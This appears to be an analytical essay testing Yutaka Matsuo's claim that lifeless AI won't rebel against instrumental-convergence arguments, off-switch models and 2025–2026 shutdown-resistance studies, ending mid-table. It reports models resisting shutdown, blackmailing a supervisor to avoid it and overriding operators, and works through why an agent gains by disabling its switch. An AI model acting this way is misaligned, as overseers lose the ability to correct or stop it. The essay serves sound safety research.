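# Yutaka Matsuo's argument that AI without life or will won't rebel

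## What Matsuo argued in 2015

Yutaka Matsuo is a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo who works on deep learning. In 2015 he published a popular book, *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will AI surpass humans?"), whose sixth chapter briefly argues that people need not fear conquest by AI. He argues, roughly, that creatures want to conquer because they want to survive and multiply, and that they want those things because they are alive. AI research produces intelligence, not life, so in his view a machine could become much cleverer than any person and still have no wish to rule anyone.

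Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers have argued nearly the same thing. Critics usually reply with instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay running, whether or not it cares about living.

### Matsuo and the boom

Matsuo received his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2002, worked at a national research institute, spent time at Stanford and returned to Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007, according to the biography in his English slides, *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*. From 2012 to 2014 he edited the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the youngest person ever to do so, according to *人工知能の未来* ("The Future of AI"), his slides for a Japanese ministry. In 2014 he became the first chair of the society's new ethics committee, so when he wrote about people's fears of AI, the field had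 also put him in charge of answering them.

Matsuo says in the afterword that he wrote the book in about two months from the end of 2014, torn between making it more thorough and getting it out as soon as possible. An official at the economy ministry had asked him to explain in lay terms what was so amazing about AI, and the presentation he made in reply became the basis of the book. He was also worried about a third AI "winter". Two earlier booms had each ended in a winter of disappointment, and he thought it would happen again if people expected the wrong things.

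Real progress in deep learning caused the third boom. In 2012 a deep-learning team entered the main yearly contest in image recognition and got about 16% of the pictures wrong, while the best earlier programs had got about 26% wrong. By February 2015 the best error rate was below the 5.1% that Matsuo gives for a human. He expected the progress to go beyond pictures. He closes chapter 5 of the book by urging a return to what he calls the field's basic thesis, that there is no reason a program could not achieve human intelligence. His reassurance in chapter 6 therefore does not depend on AI staying weak.

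Meanwhile, the public had been hearing more alarming forecasts. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, after which machines would have surpassed people and nobody could foresee the course of history. Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題* ("The 2045 problem"), presented that forecast to the Japanese AI society's annual conference, along with Kurzweil's guess that AI would become conscious around 2029. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors warned in *The Independent* that a true thinking machine "would be the biggest event in human history" and might outsmart the financial markets, as the textbook passage *Super-Intelligence and the Singularity* recounts. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016), in *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), which sets out the ethics committee's views, attributed much of the public's unease to Hollywood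 films, naming *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina*.

### The argument in steps

*Life*, in Matsuo's sense, is the property of a thing that maintains itself and makes copies of itself. A *drive* is a desire, such as the desire to survive, that a creature has whatever task it is doing. *Will* (意思) is wanting something on one's own account rather than carrying out a goal set by someone else. A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with some other goal. A courier who looks both ways before crossing a road only so that the parcels will arrive has survival as an instrumental goal. Most couriers presumably also have the drive to survive.

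With those words in place, the argument runs like this:

1. A human being is intelligence plus life.
2. The wish to conquer grows out of wants to preserve oneself and to make copies of oneself.
3. Only things that maintain and reproduce themselves have wants of that kind.
4. AI research makes intelligence. It does not make life.
5. Nobody has shown a way to give AI life.
6. So there is no need to worry about AI conquering people.

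Matsuo explained the reasoning behind steps 1 and 4 most clearly in a talk to a business audience in November 2016, *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* ("The accelerating evolution of AI and its effects on industry and society"). He said people often ask whether AI will attack humans, and answered that it will not, because life and intelligence are separate. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve a problem once there is a goal. Living things have goals of their own, which he listed as surviving, leaving offspring and helping their companions, and humans use their intelligence to pursue those goals. He described AI as a technology of intelligence, and so basically a technology for solving problems. He thought it impossible that AI would suddenly develop a living thing's desires once it passed some level of intelligence.

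One of his own examples from earlier in the same talk illustrates the separation well, though he used it there for another purpose. DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought, built a program that learned to play the video game Breakout (bat, ball, wall of bricks) from nothing but the picture on the screen. The programmers made the score its reward, so whatever it had done just before the score went up, it did more of. It started badly, improved, and eventually found that it could open a passage at the edge of the wall and rack up points that way. Its play had become much cleverer, and its final goal was exactly what it had been on the first day. On Matsuo's picture a thousandfold improvement would look the same. (There is a wrinkle. Nobody told the program to want a passage. It acquired that instrumental goal by itself, because passages lead to points.)

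In slides from December 2020 for *相対化する知性* ("Relativising intelligence"), Matsuo offered a possible explanation for why people so readily expect an intelligent machine to be ambitious. He wrote that human bodies, emotions, education and culture all originally exist for survival. Human intelligence has become inseparable from that purpose, he argued, but intelligence itself should not depend on any particular purpose. He drew human-type intelligence as one small region within the set of all possible intelligences. People who extrapolate from humans to machines are relying on that one region, where intelligence and the will to live have always come together.

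Matsuo's argument seems right as an answer to the film plot, in which a computer grows more powerful until one day it wakes up and wants things. No mechanism connects gaining power to wanting things. This is the point of steps 1 and 4, and a reader can accept both without having any view about biology. Steps 3 and 5 are harder to establish.

### Trying to make AI alive

In chapter 6, Matsuo defends his claim that AI lacks life by imagining someone who insists that AI could acquire it, and asking how. He last considers the suggestion that AI will come alive by being combined with genetic engineering. He answers that nobody has proposed any method, even one with a very slight chance of working, for combining the two into something that reproduces itself. He concludes that although the world of *The Terminator* may be familiar, there is little scientific basis for expecting it.

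Matsuo requires the other side to describe how the thing would make more of itself, and just saying "genetic engineering" doesn't meet that standard. Robots and self-copying programs, the other obvious candidates, fare differently under it.

Welding together another robot from a kit of parts is the easy part of robot reproduction. To be alive in Matsuo's sense, a robot, or a population of machines like it, would have to obtain metal and silicon, make motors and computer chips, generate electricity and repair what breaks, all without any human help. A chip factory alone depends on thousands of suppliers. In 2015 this was hopeless, for reasons that had little to do with the robot's intelligence.

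Self-copying programs are harder to classify. Computer viruses had been copying themselves for decades, so they met the "makes copies" half of the definition. They didn't meet the other half, because they run on machines that people build, power and repair, and would stop running if people stopped doing so. Someone could reply that a tapeworm depends on its host in much the same way and is certainly alive. It's not obvious how to apply Matsuo's definition here, and the case matters because a program that copies itself with small variations, some of which spread better than others, would undergo something much like natural selection.

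Genetic engineering is the weakest of the three, for the reason Matsuo gives. For the other two, we can at least name the missing parts.

Matsuo's argument also depends heavily on step 3. Showing that nobody can make AI reproduce itself proves that AI will not want to conquer anyone only if self-reproduction is a precondition for such wants. If AI could acquire them in some other way, its inability to reproduce would offer little reassurance.

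### How far the conclusion reaches

Matsuo concludes that there is no need to worry, but describes this as his conclusion "at the present time" (現時点). A few pages later, he says that a future in which AI runs out of control is not conceivable, and again specifies that this is his view at present.

Matsuo also wrote that the singularity supposes an AI that can truly design itself, which was far off, and that researchers did not yet have even the first clue to it. This claim is about AI's abilities and is separate from his argument about life, which concerns its motives. The two support each other to some extent, because an AI that designed and built its own successors would be partway to reproducing itself, and so partway to life as Matsuo defines it. If self-designing AI arrived, step 5 would need to be reconsidered.

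Matsuo then warns that experts tend to underestimate their own technology. He is an expert himself, and in the same few paragraphs he estimates that self-designing AI is a long way away. The warning doesn't affect steps 1 to 3, which are about what kind of thing has wants and don't depend on the state of the technology. It does affect step 5 and the premise about self-design, because both describe the state of the art in 2015. So "at the present time" seems to be a real qualification of his conclusion, since those two premises could become outdated.

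The committee's 2016 paper is hedged in the same way. Most of the committee's specialists rejected the idea that AI itself poses a risk, and nobody had a workable method for building an AI that improves itself. But Matsuo and colleagues conceded that they could hardly call the risk zero, since proving a negative is nearly impossible, and that experts had misjudged what a technology could do in the past.

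Matsuo ruled out only an AI that turns on people because it has come to want to, and he thought AI could still do harm. In the chapter, he says that the ethics of the people who use and make AI should be discussed before any ethics the AI itself should have. He wanted AI systems to be transparent and explainable, with control spread among many citizens. He foresaw people falling in love with programs, and arguments over whether it was acceptable to switch a program off. In the 2016 talk, he said that a machine that can recognise faces could very easily become a weapon that shoots whenever it sees one.

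Matsuo ruled out only that an AI would *suddenly* (急に) develop a survival drive as a by-product of greater ability. By his definition, intelligence solves whatever problem it is given, and nothing in that definition prevents someone from deliberately making "stay switched on" the problem. He came close to addressing this in a 2016 talk when, right after saying that AI could not suddenly develop the desires of a living thing, he said that setting goals is extremely important and that bad people may very well use AI. But he did not say, either in the talk or in the closing pages of chapter 6, that a built-in drive would overturn his conclusion.

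In their 2016 paper, Matsuo and colleagues described one study's list of the ways a malevolent AI might arise: by its developers' intent, by their mistake, from its environment, or through its own learning. They thought that study played somewhat to a popular audience. They took more seriously a paper by Google researchers on what happens when a designer gives a system the wrong goal, and another from Google DeepMind on how to stop a system that learns by reward from learning to avoid interruption. They said of these two papers that even a specialist could agree that dangerous things might really happen. This is a striking statement from Matsuo, because a system that learns to avoid being switched off has no life in his sense, yet the DeepMind researchers evidently thought the possibility real enough to design against.

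### Two readings of the third step

Step 3 is the claim that only things which maintain and reproduce themselves have wants such as the want to survive. This can be read as a historical claim that such wants have so far arisen only through evolution. Creatures that did not care whether they lived left fewer descendants, so those alive today care. It can also be read as the stronger claim that no nonliving thing could have such wants, however it was built.

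The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defended something like the stronger version. According to the heading of her essay *Robot says*, the obstacle to all-powerful AI is that computers "can't have needs, cravings or desires", not that they lack intelligence. If she is right, Matsuo's conclusion holds no matter what anyone builds or how they train it.

Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from nearly the same contrast as Matsuo and ends up worried. He writes that living organisms harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas present-day AI systems pursue only goals that come from outside. But he takes this to describe only current machines, and argues that the agency of living things could also emerge in digital systems, even ones that are not especially intelligent. He considers this a nearer and more plausible danger than runaway superintelligence.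 Anyone who holds only the historical reading of step 3 has to take this possibility seriously.

As Matsuo laid out his argument, it depends on the stronger reading. He infers from "nobody can make AI alive" that "AI will not want to conquer", which is valid only if life is the sole possible source of such wants. The historical reading alone doesn't support that inference. Even if wants have come only from evolution so far, they could still come from a programmer, or from a training process that happens to reward staying switched on.

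Matsuo could get most of what he wanted from a more modest argument, which keeps the historical reading and adds the premise that nobody is putting such wants into AI by other means, on purpose or by accident. Together these do support "no need to worry at the present time", and the extra premise was quite safe in 2015, when the state of the art was sorting photographs and playing Atari games. But it is a factual claim about what developers are doing and what their training methods produce, so somebody has to keep checking it.

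The stronger reading also seems hard to reconcile with the rest of Matsuo's views. His basic thesis is that programs can do what brains do. In the 2016 talk he traced it to Alan Turing, explaining that if the brain is an electrical circuit and its work is information processing, then a computer can do all of that work. Wanting to survive is presumably part of that work, so Matsuo would need a reason beyond "computers aren't alive" to think a computer couldn't do it.

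Taken literally, the stronger reading also fits some animals poorly. A mule is nearly always sterile, yet it will fight hard for its life. Its fear comes from its ancestors, the horses and donkeys that lived long enough to breed. That suggests the ingredient Matsuo was looking for is a history of selection, and that being able to copy oneself now is only a rough sign of that history.

LeCun and Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, based the point on evolutionary history from the start. At a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2015, the same year as Matsuo's book, they said they were fed up with the whole debate. As Matsuo and colleagues paraphrase them, people seem to confuse intelligence with human traits that come from evolution, such as the desire to survive and the potential to dominate others, and machines do not have those traits. Because this argument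 relies on evolution and doesn't mention life, it avoids the problem of the mule and the question of whether a computer virus or a tapeworm counts as maintaining itself.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun made the same case at more length in 2019, in a *Scientific American* essay called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that gives rise to the urge to dominate. Intelligence, like horns, helps an animal compete for rank but doesn't create the urge to compete. Their argument separates intelligence from life as Matsuo's does, but uses natural selection where he used self-maintenance and self-copying.

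LeCun's evolutionary version of the argument is better than Matsuo's, mostly because it names a cause. Matsuo identifies which things have the wants, while LeCun explains how they got them, so one can ask whether anything in the making of a new machine could have had the same effect. This is also the argument's weakness, because AI training resembles evolution in one respect. Evolution keeps whatever happens to work, with no designer choosing the wants that result. In the reward-based learning that Matsuo described to his audience in 2016, people choose the reward, which is an important difference, but the process also strengthens whatever behaviour happened to come before success. AI has not been through natural selection, but that leaves open what its training might select for.

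## The objection that almost any goal gives a reason to survive

Critics who appeal to instrumental convergence can grant Matsuo that AI never evolved, isn't alive and has no drive to survive. They argue that a machine can't do its job if someone switches it off, so the job gives it a reason to stay on. Survival is then an instrumental goal, whereas Matsuo considered it only as a drive.

### Survival as a means

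Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in a conference volume in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives". Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, meant by this tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. (They are instrumental goals, so his word is a little misleading here.)

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In a talk from March 2008, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful robot built only to play chess would resist attempts to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. An unplugged robot plays no more chess, so the robot would give a very low score to any action that led to its being unplugged. Copies of the robot could play more chess, and extra computing power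 would improve its play. He excluded a few odd goals from this argument, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

The example is awkward for Matsuo because Omohundro derives from the goal of playing chess a reason for self-maintenance and self-copying, Matsuo's two marks of life. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro added that it is especially easy to see why evolution rewards reproduction, but that these drives are not restricted to evolved systems. This contradicts Matsuo's third step, the claim that only living things come to want their own survival.

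The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, put the argument in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defended two theses there. According to the first, the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Matsuo could presumably sign that, and Bostrom even shares his picture of human minds as one small cluster among the possible ones. Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals, and which many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue:

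- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around can go on working towards its goal;
- keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would work on those instead;
- better reasoning and more information;
- better technology;
- more resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

Bostrom says that an agent might place no final value on its own survival and still have this reason to survive. He therefore disliked the word "drive", remarking that nearly everyone has a reason to fill in a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it.

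Bostrom can agree with Matsuo that an AI doesn't suddenly gain new final goals as it becomes more intelligent. But he also holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice its instrumental reasons. The program that learned Breakout had no information about power cables and could not have protected one. A far more capable system with the same final goal might work out that its score depends on the electricity supply and act to protect it. To an observer, this would look much like a survival instinct that had emerged with intelligence.

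The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is indifferent to people, but it could use steel, land, electricity and the atoms in human bodies to make paperclips, and humans might switch it off. If it were powerful enough, it could ruin everyone by covering the farmland with factories, without ever wishing to rule anybody. This catastrophe would be possible even if Matsuo's second step, which traces the wish to conquer to self-preservation and reproduction, were entirely correct.

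### Fetching the coffee

The paperclip example is far from any real machine, so a smaller one is more useful. Suppose a machine's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, worth 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If nobody interferes, it succeeds with probability 0.95. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off before it delivers the coffee. The machine can leave the off switch alone or disable it without penalty.

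- Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855
- Disable the switch: 0.95

Disabling the switch is better by 0.095, so a machine that picks the higher number will protect itself even though survival has no value in its goal.

A penalty of *p* for touching the switch lowers the value of disabling it to 0.95 − *p*. If *p* is greater than 0.095, the machine does better to leave the switch alone, which is worth 0.855.

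A small penalty can therefore be enough, but a finely tuned one is fragile. The threshold is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success, and a penalty of 0.1 that works when the risk of shutdown is 10% fails when the risk reaches 11%. A designer could avoid this by setting the penalty at 1, the value of the coffee itself, which would work at every level of risk. But the penalty would still cover only the act the designer had thought of, so the machine could lock the kitchen door or send the person with the switch on an errand without being penalized.

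### How common such goals are

A single coffee machine refutes the claim that only living things can have a reason to survive, but it doesn't show whether most goals give such a reason. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

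In a toy case, an agent can reach one outcome by shutting down and any of three others by continuing to run. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the largest reward, so staying on is best in 3 cases out of 4.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rather than one drawn at random, and count the ways to reassign its rewards among the states. In the toy case, four different rewards can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to an outcome where the agent keeps running in 18. Their general result covers agents that maximise average reward over the long run. If there are at least two states in which such an agent could stay forever, then for each of those states, at least as many reassignments make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal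 to end up there. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent can't leave it, so they conclude that these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it better not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

They also define an agent's "power" in a state *s*, as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

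*R* is a reward function, *V\** is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, and γ is the weight it gives to later rewards. The formula averages over many possible reward functions and subtracts the reward for the agent's current state. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random rewards. Power in this sense means having good options, which an agent could have without ruling anyone.

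The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the environment is finite, that the agent sees all of it, and that the agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated settings. The count also treats every reassignment of rewards alike, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

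Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers the most options, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. In the toy case, splitting shutdown into four outcomes makes staying out best in only 3 cases out of 7. Thorstad argues that either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all those dreams as much the same as being off, in which case we can predict little about its behaviour by counting states.

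This seems to me a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect the coffee machine's reason to avoid shutdown, which never depended on a count, only on the fact that there is no coffee in Dreamland.

### LeCun and Russell

In 2019 LeCun posted his and Zador's "Don't Fear the Terminator" on Facebook, and the argument that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a toy problem in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal agent presses the button, and Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

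LeCun gave five replies. The machine has no more reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave no way of adding new safeguards later. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. A second machine built solely to stop the first would defeat it if the two had similar computing resources.

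The last two are about who would win a fight, which implies that one is possible. The first is right about a machine that stops when its job is done. But Bostrom had considered a machine that might not stop, one told to make exactly 32 paperclips. If it maximises its expected success and has nothing else to do, it can keep checking its count forever and gathering resources for further checks.

Most of the argument was about safeguards. LeCun compared a powerful AI without them to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would build one. Russell answered that people put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, and gave the example of LeCun's employer, Facebook, which had once maximised clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed and changed the objective, which he thought was how things ought to work. Zador doubted that killing the human would be a good plan, since other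 humans would retaliate, and suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

Russell showed that machines could have a reason to survive without a survival instinct, and I think he won that narrow point. LeCun replied that he understood this perfectly well and that competent engineers would deal with it. They might, but that is a prediction about engineers, and the essay's appeal to evolution doesn't support it. Bengio, who had sided with LeCun on this question in 2015, now took a middle position. He summarized the disagreement as being about whether people can get machines' goals right. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk.

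LeCun also said that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. The coffee calculation partly supports him. Protecting the switch was worth 0.095 to the machine and could never be worth more than the coffee, while an animal's drive to survive has no such limit. But when a machine has only one goal, even a tiny advantage in reaching it is enough to decide what the machine does.

### From a reason to a catastrophe

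Philosophers have argued that even if survival would help an AI achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict disaster, one has to show that AI systems would pursue power however much it harmed humans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor.

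Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, including disabling a switch or leaving it alone, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The result differs for the coffee machine because its only goal is coffee, while Sia may care about the act itself, including whether she interfered with anyone's switch.

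Gallow does find some convergence. Sia tends to favour acts with more certain results, keeping her present desires, and choices that leave her more choices later. None of these is a bias towards staying alive. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Under one standard account of planning, random desires make her much more likely to play, because most of the possible plans involve playing. Her tendency to keep her desires is the most worrying of the three because, as Gallow notes, such an agent might not let people shut it down to change its desires. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this tendency in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

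An AI's goals aren't chosen at random, though. Gallow accepts that assumption only for the sake of argument and says that understanding the real dangers requires empirical work. So both the particular goal and how hard the system pursues it matter.

Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to survive assumes that its goal extends some way into the future, and his argument that it has reason to acquire unlimited resources assumes that getting more of them is easy. Gallow's example of a modest goal is delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible. An agent with that goal has no use for a bigger brain or a private power station, since getting them would only delay the milk. But it still has a small reason to keep people away from the off switch until it has delivered the milk. A short-range goal can therefore make an agent resist shutdown without making it anything like a paperclip maximiser.

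The system must also be able to plan in the physical world, where its off switch is. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to consider anything but chess moves. This is correct about ordinary chess programs and about the program that played Breakout. LeCun made a similar point in 2019, when he denied that anyone had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Neither objection would apply to a system that can plan in the real world.

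### Designs that remove the incentive

Some researchers accept the calculation in the coffee example and try to change its inputs. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues did this with a model they called the off-switch game. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The crucial change is that the robot is unsure how good its plan is for the human.

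Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case holds, the human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an expected value of 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, because the human's decision whether to use it depends on whether the plan is good.

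The robot's incentive to wait depends on its doubt about its plan and on the human's judgment. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain its plan is good, like the coffee machine, gains nothing by waiting.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied agents that do know what they want. He proved that if their preferences meet a few conditions that seem harmless, these agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. An agent that cares more about the distant future will give up more to control the button.

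Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a coffee machine would prefer ten minutes that end with coffee to ten minutes that end without it, but would have no preference between either of those and being off after two minutes. Disabling the switch only makes a longer run more likely, and the machine doesn't prefer longer runs to shorter ones, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to disable the switch. This leaves the question of whether developers can reliably train powerful systems to have such preferences. But if the design works, engineers can remove the convergence, as Omohundro's definition of a drive allows.

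### What a defender of Matsuo can keep

Much of Matsuo's argument holds up against this objection. He was right that intelligence does not come with final goals, and the people who press the objection mostly agree with him. He was also right that a machine need not hate anyone or want to rule. Its reason to survive is only as strong as its reason to do its job, and can disappear when the job is done. A defender can add, as Gallow and Thorstad do, that nobody has shown that instrumental convergence alone leads to catastrophe.

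The third step can be kept only if "want" means valuing survival for its own sake, which perhaps only living things, or things with an evolutionary history, do. But then the conclusion no longer follows, because the coffee machine disables its switch without wanting survival in that sense. If "want" also covers instrumental goals, the conclusion would follow, but the third step is false.

Matsuo could still make the more modest argument that nobody is putting such wants into AI, but its extra premise would now have to cover instrumental goals too. He would have to assume that the AI people actually build has no goal, and no skill at pursuing one, that would make interfering with its own shutdown worthwhile. The fact that the machines aren't alive doesn't support that assumption.

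## Whether AI systems resist people without being given a survival drive

None of the leading AI companies set out to build a system that wants to survive, so the models of 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of Matsuo's argument. On a simple reading, his argument implies that a system without a survival drive will let people switch it off. On a more careful reading, the system might still interfere with its own shutdown to complete its task, as the coffee machine does, but it should stop interfering once the task is done or people make clear that they want it to stop. A system with a survival drive would keep resisting in both cases.

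### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, a study of whether AI systems prevent or delay being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told each one partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

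The simple reading of Matsuo's argument therefore fails, but the careful reading does better, because models resisted shutdown less often when Palisade told them to comply with a shutdown request. The rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when Palisade added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction."

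Thorstad thinks most of these results could count as evidence against widespread resistance, since the resistance came largely from one model. That's fair for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time.

A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. The model complied only if it went straight on to the shutdown, so pausing to save its work counted as a failure. Over 1,000 runs of each version, it complied:

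- 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown;
- 84% of the time when the prompt warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply;
- 100% of the time when the prompt also made clear that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and how to comply;
- 100% of the time with those clear instructions plus the news that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped;
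- 100% of the time when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The last two versions are the most useful for testing Matsuo's argument, because a system with a drive to survive should object to being wiped, and being wiped threatens its survival as much after the maths as before.

There are two reasons for caution. The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most often in Palisade's tests. Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply after receiving no advance instruction, and in 89% of those where it failed to comply after a simple warning. How a model responds to a shutdown it thinks is pretend reveals little about what it would do in a real one.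 The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but allowed that noise in the results could be hiding a mild preference for survival.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues object to the whole approach of research on AI "scheming". They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers collected impressive anecdotes while unknowingly prompting the animals to make the right signs. They criticize the scheming studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing results in terms of beliefs and desires that the data don't support.

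They object to the shutdown tests because a model given two conflicting orders will waver between them. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, will waver too, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. This is a good argument against inferring a survival instinct from Palisade's numbers, and DeepMind's versions of the test are the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. The argument is less reassuring about safety, because wavering over a shutdown order, unlike wavering over dessert, may keep a model from being switched off.

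### Blackmail, and what happened to it

The most famous example comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). As Thorstad recounts it, researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed the supervisor to stop the shutdown. Models from other companies did similar things, and Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, cite blackmail rates of up to 96%. A commenter on the DeepMind post said that models in this study seemed to resist even when nobody had given them a specific goal. If so, the careful reading of Matsuo is harder to defend, because an assigned task can't explain the resistance.

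Summerfield and colleagues reply that the scenario was built to produce blackmail. Anthropic says it closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. This limits what we can infer from the 96% figure about how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why they did it at all.

The behaviour has since largely disappeared from this test. Cooper and Velásquez repeated two of the scenarios in 2026, and no model took the harmful action. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero. This is partly because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the ones in the evaluation (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic didn't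 train the later models on such scenarios, so their zeros are better evidence that the models' behaviour has improved.

Google also reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models from several companies still overrode their operators, mostly openly and for reasons other than their own survival.

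### Shutdown requests on newer models

The best check on newer models is *ShutdownMod* (2026), which is much less dramatic than the blackmail scenario. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop, and noted what each of seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their real operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

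These rates are far below Palisade's, but doubt about the request doesn't explain all the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check and planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read as they worked. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer.

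| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
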